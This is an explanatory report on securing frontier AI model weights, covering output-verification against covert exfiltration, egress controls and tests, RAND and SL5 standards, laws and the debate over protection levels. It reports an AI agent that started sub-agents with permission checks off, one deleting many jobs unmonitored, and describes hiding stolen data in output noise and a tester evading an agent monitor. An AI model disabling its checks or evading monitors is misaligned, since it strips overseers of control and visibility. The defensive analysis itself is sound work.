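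The match isn't perfect, because accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. An intruder could hide stolen data in these harmless differences, so the researchers measured how much would fit, using 500 prompts and four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, an intruder avoiding detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would make theft more than 200 times slower.

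If the same factor held for the public service sending 4 MB/s, moving 1 TB would take about 19 months instead of 2.9 days. A copy one-eighth the size would take 72 days instead of nine hours, which is still too short for a developer that might take three months to notice an intruder.

A commercial service may also give an intruder more room to hide data in its answers than the laboratory setup did. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the answers had more than one continuation. The figure was 0.2% for a Llama model on their own machine.

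The verification server already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this makes verification three to five times as efficient as generating the answer, so checking 10% of answers would add about 2–3% to the computing cost. Small samples can be enough to find careless thieves. If 1% of answers are abnormal, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

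False alarms may be a bigger problem than the computing required. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. Checking every token at a million tokens a second would produce up to 10,000 false flags a second at 1%, or 100 at 0.01%. Before anyone can act on the scores, a developer has to combine them by user, machine or period, and the paper leaves that choice to each developer.

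**Assumptions.** The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The intruder hasn't compromised the verification server.
- The log is complete, and nobody can alter it.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the server will check.
- The intruder can't choose or influence the seed.
- Every outgoing message answers a request, and there is no other way out.

The fourth condition conflicts with the paper's description of the attacker, which allows outsiders to choose seeds. An operator that wants the stronger guarantee should generate seeds itself and not let customers set them.

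The verification server also needs a copy of the weights, so it must be protected too. But it only has to send out its verdicts, so it can run under a far lower outbound cap than the serving nodes.

The method doesn't cover theft through employees' computers, backups, timing signals or physical access. It also doesn't stop a customer from training an imitation on the model's answers, because those answers are genuine. The experiments didn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the main model to verify. The check can detect a theft, but it can't prevent one unless the system holds each answer until it passes.

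### Default-deny networking

All of this assumes that data can leave only through the monitored route. Under a default-deny rule, the network blocks every outgoing connection that the operator hasn't explicitly allowed. Kubernetes lets pods connect anywhere unless a policy restricts them. This policy blocks all outgoing connections from the pods in one namespace:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
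kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all-egress
  namespace: model-serving
spec:
  podSelector: {}          # every pod in the namespace
  policyTypes: [Egress]    # no allowed destinations listed
```

The operator then adds the few destinations a server needs: the weight store, the key service, the log collector and an internal name server. Responses to customers need no exception, because they travel back over connections the gateway opened. The policy limits where a server can send data but not how fast, and it has no effect if the cluster's network software doesn't support it. As with write access, the operator should also enforce the list outside the nodes, with a firewall.

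Some exceptions allow more outbound traffic than intended. A rule that allows a cloud provider's whole storage service may also allow uploads to other customers' buckets, so it should be limited to the developer's own account or bucket. A name server that forwards queries to the internet can also be used to send data out. Logs and error reports are outbound data too, and a crash report that includes the server's memory may contain weights.

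OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research environment allowed outgoing traffic only to listed internet destinations. Such a rule works only if the software enforcing it does, as the Hugging Face incident showed. If a route that should be blocked is open, a rate cap on separate equipment can still limit the damage, as long as the route passes through that equipment.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the systems that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the bandwidth limits over time until even an intruder who had compromised much of its infrastructure would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. In the accompanying report, Anthropic describes the control as experimental, whereas much of the rest of its security programme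 consists of standard practices. It also says that it may eventually need to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic says that setting the limits also forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which made it better at detecting attacks. That benefit is plausible even if the first limits were too high to stop a theft. The company didn't give a rate in either document, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

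### A fast path in and a slow path out

A serving node needs to receive data much faster than it sends it. To load the example model in 100 seconds, it has to receive 10 GB/s. If 50 nodes together generate a million tokens a second, each sends only 80 kB/s of text, so the inbound rate is 125,000 times the outbound rate. An ordinary network connection with equal speeds in both directions would give a thief far more outbound capacity than the service needs.

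The operator can't simply cap everything a node sends at 80 kB/s. A computer that receives data normally has to acknowledge it, and if those acknowledgements amount to 0.5% of the download, a node loading at 10 GB/s sends 50 MB/s back to the store. A strict cap on that connection would slow every cold start. A better design uses two separate paths:

- **The storage path** is fast in both directions but leads only to the weight store. Nodes have no permission to write there, so an intruder can't use the store to pass a copy to a less protected network.
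- **The customer path** leads to the gateway and has a low outbound cap. The equipment that enforces the cap should be outside the nodes, under different administrators.

Direct transfers between nodes can stay fast if they remain inside the same boundary. The store needs a boundary too, because it can send weights at full speed to every node. If it accepts connections from office computers or the internet, a thief can avoid the slow path. Backup systems and the machines that publish new versions create the same risk if they accept those connections.

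### Testing both directions

NIST's catalogue of security controls, on which the SL5 draft builds, requires organizations to run exfiltration tests but lets them decide how often. The tests should send random data, never real weights, to a machine that the operator owns. Small files are enough, because even a 10 MB file takes 1,000 seconds to send under a 10 kB/s cap. If the transfer finishes in a few seconds, the cap isn't working.

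| Test | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Start one node, then all 50, with the outbound cap on | Loading takes as long as it did without the cap | The cap also restricts the storage path |
| Connect from a serving pod to a test machine that isn't on the allowed list | The connection fails, and the attempt appears in the log | The policy is missing, or the network software ignores it |
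| Repeat the attempt as the node's administrator | The connection still fails | Only the node enforces the rule |
| Send random data through the customer path from one node as fast as possible | The rate stays at the cap, and an alarm goes off | The limiter allows long bursts, or nobody set up the alarm |
| Do the same from all 50 nodes at once | The total stays at the network's cap | The cap applies to each node separately |
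| Send a small amount every hour for a week | The monitoring system reports the accumulated total | Alarms look only at short peaks |

The fourth and fifth tests can delay customers' answers, so the operator should run them on spare nodes or at a quiet time. The operator should repeat all six tests when the service adds voice, images or video, because engineers will probably have to raise the cap for the new output, and the old estimate of how long a theft would take will no longer be accurate.

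## What standards and laws require, and how well developers comply

Developers largely decide for themselves whether to run such tests. Laws in the European Union and California make the largest developers responsible for protecting their weights, but let them choose most of the controls. The detailed lists of controls appear in voluntary standards.

### RAND's framework for SL3

RAND's 2024 benchmarks describe each security level in fairly general terms, but in August 2026 RAND defined SL3 through 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders. It adapted them from NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, and designed them so that a developer can introduce them in stages. RAND estimates that completing all 262 takes six to 12 months. That works out to five to ten a week, which is probably realistic only for a company that already has many in place.

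The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, while RAND's 2024 report listed 38. If the 31 come from that list, the framework leaves out seven, close to the eight or nine that RAND judged attackers below OC4 unable to use. A developer could therefore adopt every control and still be exposed to techniques that only states can use.

The NIST catalogue covers all of an organization's security. These are the controls in it that bear most directly on a weight store:

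| Control in the catalogue | What it could mean for the example model |
|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | Two people approve each new version, full copy and policy change |
| AC-6, least privilege | Serving nodes can read the weights but not write them |
| AU-9, protection of audit information | People who can read the weights can't edit the access log |
| SC-28, protection of information at rest | The store, caches and backups hold encrypted files |
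| SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity | Each node checks the files against a signed manifest |
| SC-7(10), prevention of exfiltration | The operator limits outbound data and tests the limit |
| MP-6, media sanitization | The operator erases a node's disk before another team gets it |

Many of these controls contain blanks for the organization to fill in. The dual authorization control, for example, doesn't specify which actions need two people. One developer might require a second approval for every full copy of the weights, and another only for deleting them, and both could claim to have the control. An organization can meet SC-28 by protecting confidentiality, integrity or both, so a developer that meets it may not be protecting its weights from alteration.

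General advice gives developers even more latitude. A separate RAND guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and also advises developers more generally to encrypt weights and restrict access to authorized personnel. A store with ordinary disk encryption and 300 authorized readers could arguably comply with the more general advice.

### The draft SL5 standard

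The SL5 draft also builds on the NIST catalogue, but for a different purpose. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The task force's technical side includes about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, governments and data centres. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare.

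Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at RAND's OC5 level. They expect a developer close to automating its own AI research to get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them, so they can accept a network that would be useless for serving the public.

The draft's protected assets include weights, research software, inputs that an attacker could use to plant a backdoor, and outputs that a competitor could use to imitate the model. The draft lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as objectives, so it treats tampering as a separate threat from theft.

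The isolated SL5 network may span several buildings. Each connection between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product isn't enough to expose the traffic. Training, inference and fine-tuning take place inside the network in Weight Enclaves, each confined to a single facility. In a cold start, the enclaves' rule that code must be tested and signed would apply to the loader, the drivers and the serving program, so even a small update would have to be tested first. Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

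Four of the requirements show why a developer can't leave SL5 until it needs it:

- **Buildings.** Rooms with access to protected information must follow a version of the US intelligence agencies' construction rules, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, radio shielding and normally no windows.
- **Racks.** Enclave machines that process protected models need enclosures that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power.
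- **Accelerators.** Chip makers have to include security features before they finalize a design, so customers must ask for them years ahead. Buyers would also test a sample of finished chips, for example to confirm that the host can't read protected memory.
- **Staff.** Two people with the highest clearance must always be present in a protected room and must escort everyone else. The company repeats its background checks every 13 months for those staff and every 18 months for staff at the lowest level.

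Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in their draft. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They would require developers to screen all incoming data for content meant to corrupt a model, but concede that the best available methods don't work against sophisticated attackers. They also doubt whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. The draft counts misaligned AI models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) as insiders, but has no measures specific to them yet.

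The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head of information security. Their contributions don't commit either company to the standard, and according to the draft, the people acknowledged may not endorse everything in it.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. NIST is planning five overlays for AI, covering generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The overlay for developers looks most relevant to stored weights, and NIST lists model weights among the components the series will address.

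NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* so far lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, not developers of large language models. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 because an executive order had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but it announced no new draft. Since there is not yet a finished NIST overlay for AI weights that developers could claim to meet, RAND's SL3 controls are the closest available substitute.

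### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act doesn't define "adequate". One of its recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, mentions model theft and accidental leaks and suggests securing weights through access controls.

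The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. An appendix lists measures for unreleased weights, such as keeping a register of every device that holds them, encrypting them in storage and transit, and decrypting them only into temporary memory. The last measure would rule out the plaintext disk caches that many operators use to speed up cold starts. Signatories can use other measures if they achieve the same goal.

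California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. "Unreleased" presumably covers a model that customers can use but not download. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that openly leaves state attackers out of its framework doesn't break the law by failing to stop them. Violations include ignoring the framework and making materially false statements about following it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

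New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the reporting deadline. SB 53 counts unauthorized access to weights, or their alteration or theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the example model and secretly used it for a year, and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft on that ground. A signatory of the EU code would have to report it within five days of finding out.

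In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter definition of a critical safety incident for future legislation. It would include any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights, whether or not it caused harm. Alteration would count only if it was unauthorized, deliberate and malicious, so an engineer who overwrote a published version by mistake wouldn't trigger a report. This definition suits weight theft better than California's, because by the time someone is injured, it is too late to warn other developers about the same attacker.

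| Source | Binding? | Theft of weights | Alteration of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Part of the duty to provide "adequate" security; a recital names theft | Only through the same general duty |
| EU code of practice | No, but signatories use it to show compliance | Detailed measures, and a report within five days | Not named in the main security commitment |
| SB 53 | Yes | The developer must publish its protections and follow them | The same |
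| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Close to California's rules | Close to California's rules |
| SL3 framework and SL5 draft | No | The main concern of both | An explicit objective of the SL5 draft |
| Anthropic's proposal | No | Always reportable | Reportable if deliberate and malicious |

None of the binding laws in the table requires a developer to reach a particular RAND level. In a separate report, RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, to find lessons for the US government and AI developers.

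### What developers promise

Anthropic is the most explicit of the three large developers about the attackers it doesn't claim to stop. It protects its more capable models under a tier called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company aims for strong protection against most attackers who try to steal weights, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes three groups:

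- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated" insiders, the category whose size Habryka and an Anthropic employee disputed

The last exclusion matters most for comparing the two scales. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, and those who can get into the systems that process a model are best placed to copy it. ASL-3 covers only insiders who cannot get into those systems. On this point, Anthropic's stated goal is lower than SL3, even if many of its controls would also count towards SL3.

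Anthropic lists ten notable controls. Besides the egress limits described earlier, they include a second employee's approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, a list of approved software for employees' computers, and automatic blocks on writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and another control rejects sensitive operations from unapproved networks even if the credentials are valid.

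Nearly all ten descriptions in Anthropic's list concern theft. Requiring a second approval and allowing only approved software would also hinder tampering, but the list doesn't mention signed manifests or hash checks when a server loads a model. Anthropic may well have such checks, since it presents the list as a selection, but an outsider can't confirm this from the report.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy listed the controls required for each tier. The company dropped those lists because it found them "overly rigid". Its security staff now have more freedom to replace a weak control with a better one, but outsiders have less to check.

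Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. According to a commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company listed the same ten controls and still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attackers, saying that no frontier developer could yet stop them. It also expects protection to get harder because new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security, AI is improving attackers' skills faster than defences, and theft becomes more attractive as developers close off easier ways to misuse or imitate their models. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. It has good reasons not to publish weaknesses, but readers can't tell how much of the list to rely on.

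Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale for its security commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. These recommendations are not evidence that the company has reached those levels.

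OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that reach a capability level it calls "High", but doesn't express the requirement in RAND levels. Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 *Financial Times* report describes fingerprint checks at some OpenAI office rooms, isolated computers for much of the company's technology, and a default-deny rule for internet connections. Isolation can protect the copies of a model used for research and training, but it can't fully protect the copies that serve the public, because their servers must send answers out.

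### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were "at or just below" SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

One named expert, Brianna Rosen, gave a similar assessment in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen, who once worked for the US National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, said the companies were "not even fully at" SL3 and well below what they would need against China. Gupta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, who said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

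Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required companies and governments to work together. OpenAI said that securing its models was a priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek summary of the article. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

The rating is plausible, at least for Anthropic, because its own exclusion of sophisticated insiders is consistent with it. But the rating is imprecise. The public accounts don't identify who carried out the assessments, when, or against which version of SL3. With 262 controls, "just below" could mean lacking five or 50, and a missing second approval for copying weights would matter far more than an overdue training course. The two companies may also differ from each other. RAND had published its full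 framework only 14 weeks earlier, so a developer that started on it then would not be expected to have finished. However, the SL3 benchmark had been public since May 2024, so both companies had had two and a half years to work towards it.

### What an outside assessor should ask for

A policy document records what a company intends, but it can't show that a control is switched on everywhere, has stayed on, or stops anyone.

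Anthropic's disclosures show that a developer's report can overstate its safeguards, although this example doesn't involve weights. The company's February 2026 report listed real-time filters against biological misuse among the safeguards for its ASL-3 models. Those filters had already been off for about nine months on traffic from human feedback vendors, and they stayed off until April. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models through that channel. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they caught. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August report corrected the risk rating in the February one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure, but an assessor who had read only the February report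 would have concluded that the filters were working.

A second incident is more relevant to weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. None of the agents was monitored, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Copying a file doesn't make anything disappear, so the same lack of monitoring could have hidden a theft.

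An assessor should therefore ask for evidence from the running systems:

| Evidence | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Inventory of every copy of the weights | Does it match the storage records of each cloud provider, including caches, snapshots and backups? |
| Actual permissions on the store and the key service | How many people and programs can both read and decrypt? |
| Write tests from nodes that the assessor chooses | Do they fail even for the node's administrator? |
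| A cold start with a deliberately altered test model | Does the node refuse to load it, and does the alarm reach a person? |
| Access and key-release logs for a week that the assessor chooses | Does every read and key release match an ordered start? |
| Outbound transfer tests with random data | Does the total stay under the cap, and how quickly does someone respond? |
| The full report from outside testers | Which attackers did they imitate, what was off limits, and which flaws remain? |
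| A list of exceptions and disabled controls | Who approved each one, and when does it end? |

The inventory has to include models that customers never see. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The inventory also has to cover every provider. In February, Anthropic offered its main models through three outside cloud services as well as its own, so a control that works in one may be missing in another.

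Comparing the logged reads with the expected total can reveal extra or missing reads. If the example fleet starts 20 nodes every morning and each loads the 1 TB of weights from the store, a week's log should show 140 TB of reads. A total of 143 TB would mean that somebody read the equivalent of three extra copies. A total of 100 TB would mean that some nodes loaded the weights from somewhere else or that the log is incomplete.

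Small samples of nodes are less reliable than they seem. If five of the 50 nodes can write to the store by mistake, a test of ten randomly chosen nodes has a 31% chance of missing all five. Testing 25 nodes cuts the chance to about 2.5%. Since the write test takes minutes and the operator can automate it, the assessor should ask for results from all 50 nodes and then repeat a few of the tests in person.

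The assessor also needs to see what the company has redacted, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and should have time to attack the controls as well as inspect them. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get around Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August.

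## The arguments over how strongly to protect frontier weights

An assessor can find out how well a developer protects its weights but can't determine how strong that protection should be. Hardly anyone disputes that developers should protect weights from criminals. People disagree about whether developers should go further and reach SL5, which would cost billions of dollars and change how researchers work.

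### The case for strong protection

The argument for preparing now runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer can't recall a stolen copy of its weights.
2. The thief can remove the copy's safeguards and run it out of the developer's sight.
3. The copy saves the thief the cost of training, so people who could never have built such a model can have one.
4. Some future model will be so dangerous, or so valuable to a rival state, that its theft would be a disaster.
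5. Facilities that could keep out a leading state take years to build.
6. Developers and governments should therefore start building them before that model exists.

There is good evidence for the claims about recall, safeguards and cost. Safeguards are easy to remove, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 entries under "abliterated", the term for models without them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Most of the disagreement starts with the claim about a future disaster, which is a forecast. The SL5 Task Force has in mind a model that can do AI research almost unaided, and Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028.

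In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report on weights, writes that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be years from managing it. He wants the White House to coordinate two to three years of work on software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. The buildings would come in three stages: a feasibility study, small pilot sites that run models but don't train them, and a full data centre costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the data centre and operate it with private partners. A pilot site could also take in a model that turned out to be dangerous only after training.

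The goal is "optionality", meaning the tools would be ready but nobody would have to use them yet. Even a sceptic who sees only a modest chance of needing SL5 might pay to have it available. Nevo says that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. Preparing the tools would still take money and scarce security engineers away from other work.

The task force is starting now mainly because developers can't add these protections at short notice. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that operators are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, so every year of delay probably leaves more buildings that would be hard to convert. Thiergart wrote in *Security* in May 2025 that the task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years. The draft standard of March 2026 gives a target of 2028 or 2029, so the date may already have slipped a little.

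The sources making this case share several contributors, so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent findings. Nevo is also an author of RAND's report on research ideas and a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*, and the SL5 draft acknowledges three of that paper's other authors.

### Whether anyone can keep out a leading state

Some people doubt that SL5 would work even if someone built it. An OC5 attacker can spend $1 billion on one operation, and the developer has to keep using the weights the attacker wants to steal. Nevo concedes that no existing facility or plan allows full use of frontier systems while defending them against such an operation. A company might also be unwilling to accept the isolation SL5 requires, buy something weaker and call it SL5.

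Imperfect protection can still be useful. Even the leading states can run only a handful of OC5 operations a year. If a developer were at SL4, a state would have to use one of those operations to steal the weights and give up another target.

Cutting the number of people who can read the weights also helps against insiders. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo put the chance of a leak at almost two-thirds if 50 employees have access and the chief executive is 98% sure that each won't leak the weights. With five employees, it would be about 10%.

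Governments could also try to deter theft by threatening to punish the thief. Gekker and colleagues put a national deterrence strategy first in their table of most important priorities. It would combine a detailed, largely classified policy with a shorter public warning of consequences such as sanctions. They say the US government can usually tell who carried out a major cyberattack but has more trouble proving it in public. Deterrence also depends on someone noticing the theft, and a thief who only copies files may leave no sign, so it is probably better suited to preventing sabotage, which the victim sees.

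### How long a stolen model keeps its value

If anyone can soon download a model that is just as good, a thief gains only a head start. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight model was four months behind the leading model on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it counted back to the last date when the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap grows to six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the earlier leading model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) quotes a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

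Four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag for the models that most need protection. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. Its comparison also leaves out models without enough public test results, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. A thief inside one of these companies could take a model months before its release. For hacking ability, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

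Nevo argued in 2024 that the value of an older stolen model depends on what the thief wants. A country competing for economic advantage would care that newer models had overtaken it, but someone planning an atrocity wouldn't, because the model would be as dangerous as before. This counters the objection that developers will soon have something better, but it is a weaker argument if everyone can soon download an equivalent, because the person planning the atrocity could wait for that instead.

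In that case, the theft leaves defenders less time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A few extra months are worth a lot to defenders when attackers can work that quickly and cheaply.

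The short gap also makes a modest defence more useful, because a developer that can't prevent theft forever may still be able to delay it until the model has lost most of its value. In the earlier example, a thief limited to 10 kB/s needs 4.8 months to move a copy compressed to one-eighth of its size. If the transfer began on the day of release, an average open-weight competitor would catch up before the transfer finished. In hacking ability, the stolen model would by then still be ahead, but only by a month or two.

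The gap could widen again if companies, or their governments, decided to keep the most dangerous models private instead of publishing them. A stolen copy would then stay valuable for longer.

### Taking the answers or the ideas instead

Rivals may not need to steal weights to build competitive models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of taking US research through distillation (training on another model's answers). If the accusations are true, distillation is easier than RAND's experts thought in 2024.

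The possibility of distillation is still a poor reason to neglect the security of stored weights. Distillation requires computing power and produces an imitation, which may be worse than the original. It also relies on the model's answers, which pass through accounts that the developer can monitor and close. Someone who steals the weights gets the original and needs no further contact with the developer.

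Protecting research ideas from theft competes more seriously with protecting weights for the security budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company eight months behind its competitor on methods alone would need twice the computing power for the same result. Their example of a valuable idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every large language model they trained afterwards.

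| | Weights | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gains | A working model at once | Better models in several later generations |
| What the thief still needs | Machines to run it | Computing power, data and skilled engineers for training |
| Where the developer keeps them | Files on a limited number of servers | Code, documents, chat messages and people's memories |
| How they can leak | Usually through a large transfer | Sometimes in one conversation |
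| How long they stay valuable | Until freely available models catch up | From weeks to years |

For most developers, the weights are still the right thing to guard first. Criminals and terrorists can't train a frontier model, so a stolen method would be of little direct use to them. The weights are also easier to contain than the methods. RAND's two frameworks fit this order because a copy of the weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, so protecting those methods starts with protecting the weights.

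The order of priority is less clear against a state that has plenty of chips and engineers. Such a state may gain more from stealing the methods than the weights, and a developer that spent its whole security budget on the weights would leave the methods exposed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for different targets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas. Their first two levels for ideas are cheap and consist mostly of good practice, so a developer can adopt them without taking much money from protecting the weights.

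### What isolation costs research and safety

The SL5 draft's rule that only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave would slow research on a model's internals, including safety research. The draft's limits on transfers could also rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which the sites would exchange updates by courier once a day.

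Experts in RAND's study of research ideas disagreed sharply over whether strong security was worth the cost for a particular company, though both sides generally accepted that it was needed and would be expensive. Views also differed by professional background. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of measures such as shielded rooms, which most of those from the intelligence world considered essential.

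The usual reply is to build the secure facilities now and move only a few models into them. That limits the harm to research, but those models would be the most dangerous ones, which safety researchers most need to study. A developer that adopts SL5 should therefore reserve machines and reviewers inside the enclave for safety work. Otherwise, safety researchers would compete with revenue-earning teams for the same signing queue.

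Theft can harm safety work too. If a rival obtains the leading model, the developer loses a lead it might have used for more careful testing. Whether it would have done so is uncertain, so the strength of this reply depends on the developer's intentions.

### Secrecy, power and the letter on open weights

Strong protection may also leave a few companies in control of very capable systems that outsiders can't inspect. The programmer and blogger antirez argues that the first serious AI incident is very likely to happen inside a frontier laboratory, for example while testing a new model. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced mainly to a research model used only internally, gives that argument some support. SL5 could make the problem worse, because fewer employees would see the model and vetting might involve classified contracts. Nevo's data centre would also put the government in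 charge of the building.

But a developer can stop people from copying a file and still let them examine the model, for example in the restricted rooms described earlier. Some security measures also limit what the company's leaders can do. If no one person can change the weights, a chief executive can't give the model a hidden loyalty without help. These benefits depend on rules that bind executives and on inspectors whom the company can't dismiss, but the SL5 draft has the company's own security chief accredit its facilities.

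Similar worries appear in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of 24 July 2026 that Microsoft (2026) published. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among its signatories by 2 August. The signatories urge the US government not to prohibit open weights. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams can find flaws in a public model. They also warn that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". CBS News reported that Hugging Face had to turn to open-weight models during the July attack because the safeguards on leading closed models blocked part of its investigation.

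Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post that he agreed with much of it, including the benefits for competition and customers' control. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and said the opposite seemed at least as likely. He has also said that Anthropic never advocated a ban.

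This dispute is about publication, and neither position implies that unpublished weights need little protection. Google and OpenAI both signed, although they offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). A company can consistently want the freedom to publish one model while keeping another secret. The warning that closed models can suffer breaches is, if anything, a reason to protect them better.

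A secret theft also brings few of the benefits that the signatories describe, because defenders, researchers and smaller companies don't get the model. So someone who thinks a model should be public has good reason to prefer publication to theft by one state. A developer that publishes its weights still has to protect their integrity, because any changes an attacker made to the files before release would reach everyone who downloads them.

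### Who should pay

Nevo gives two reasons why companies, left to themselves, will spend too little on security. First, other people bear most of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, for example, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Second, a developer that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

A made-up example shows how large the first problem can be. Suppose a secure data centre costs $30 billion and makes a disastrous theft ten percentage points less likely. The theft would cost the developer $50 billion and everyone else $450 billion. On average, the data centre saves the developer $5 billion and society as a whole $50 billion. It is therefore worth its price to society, but a developer that paid for it would lose $25 billion on average.

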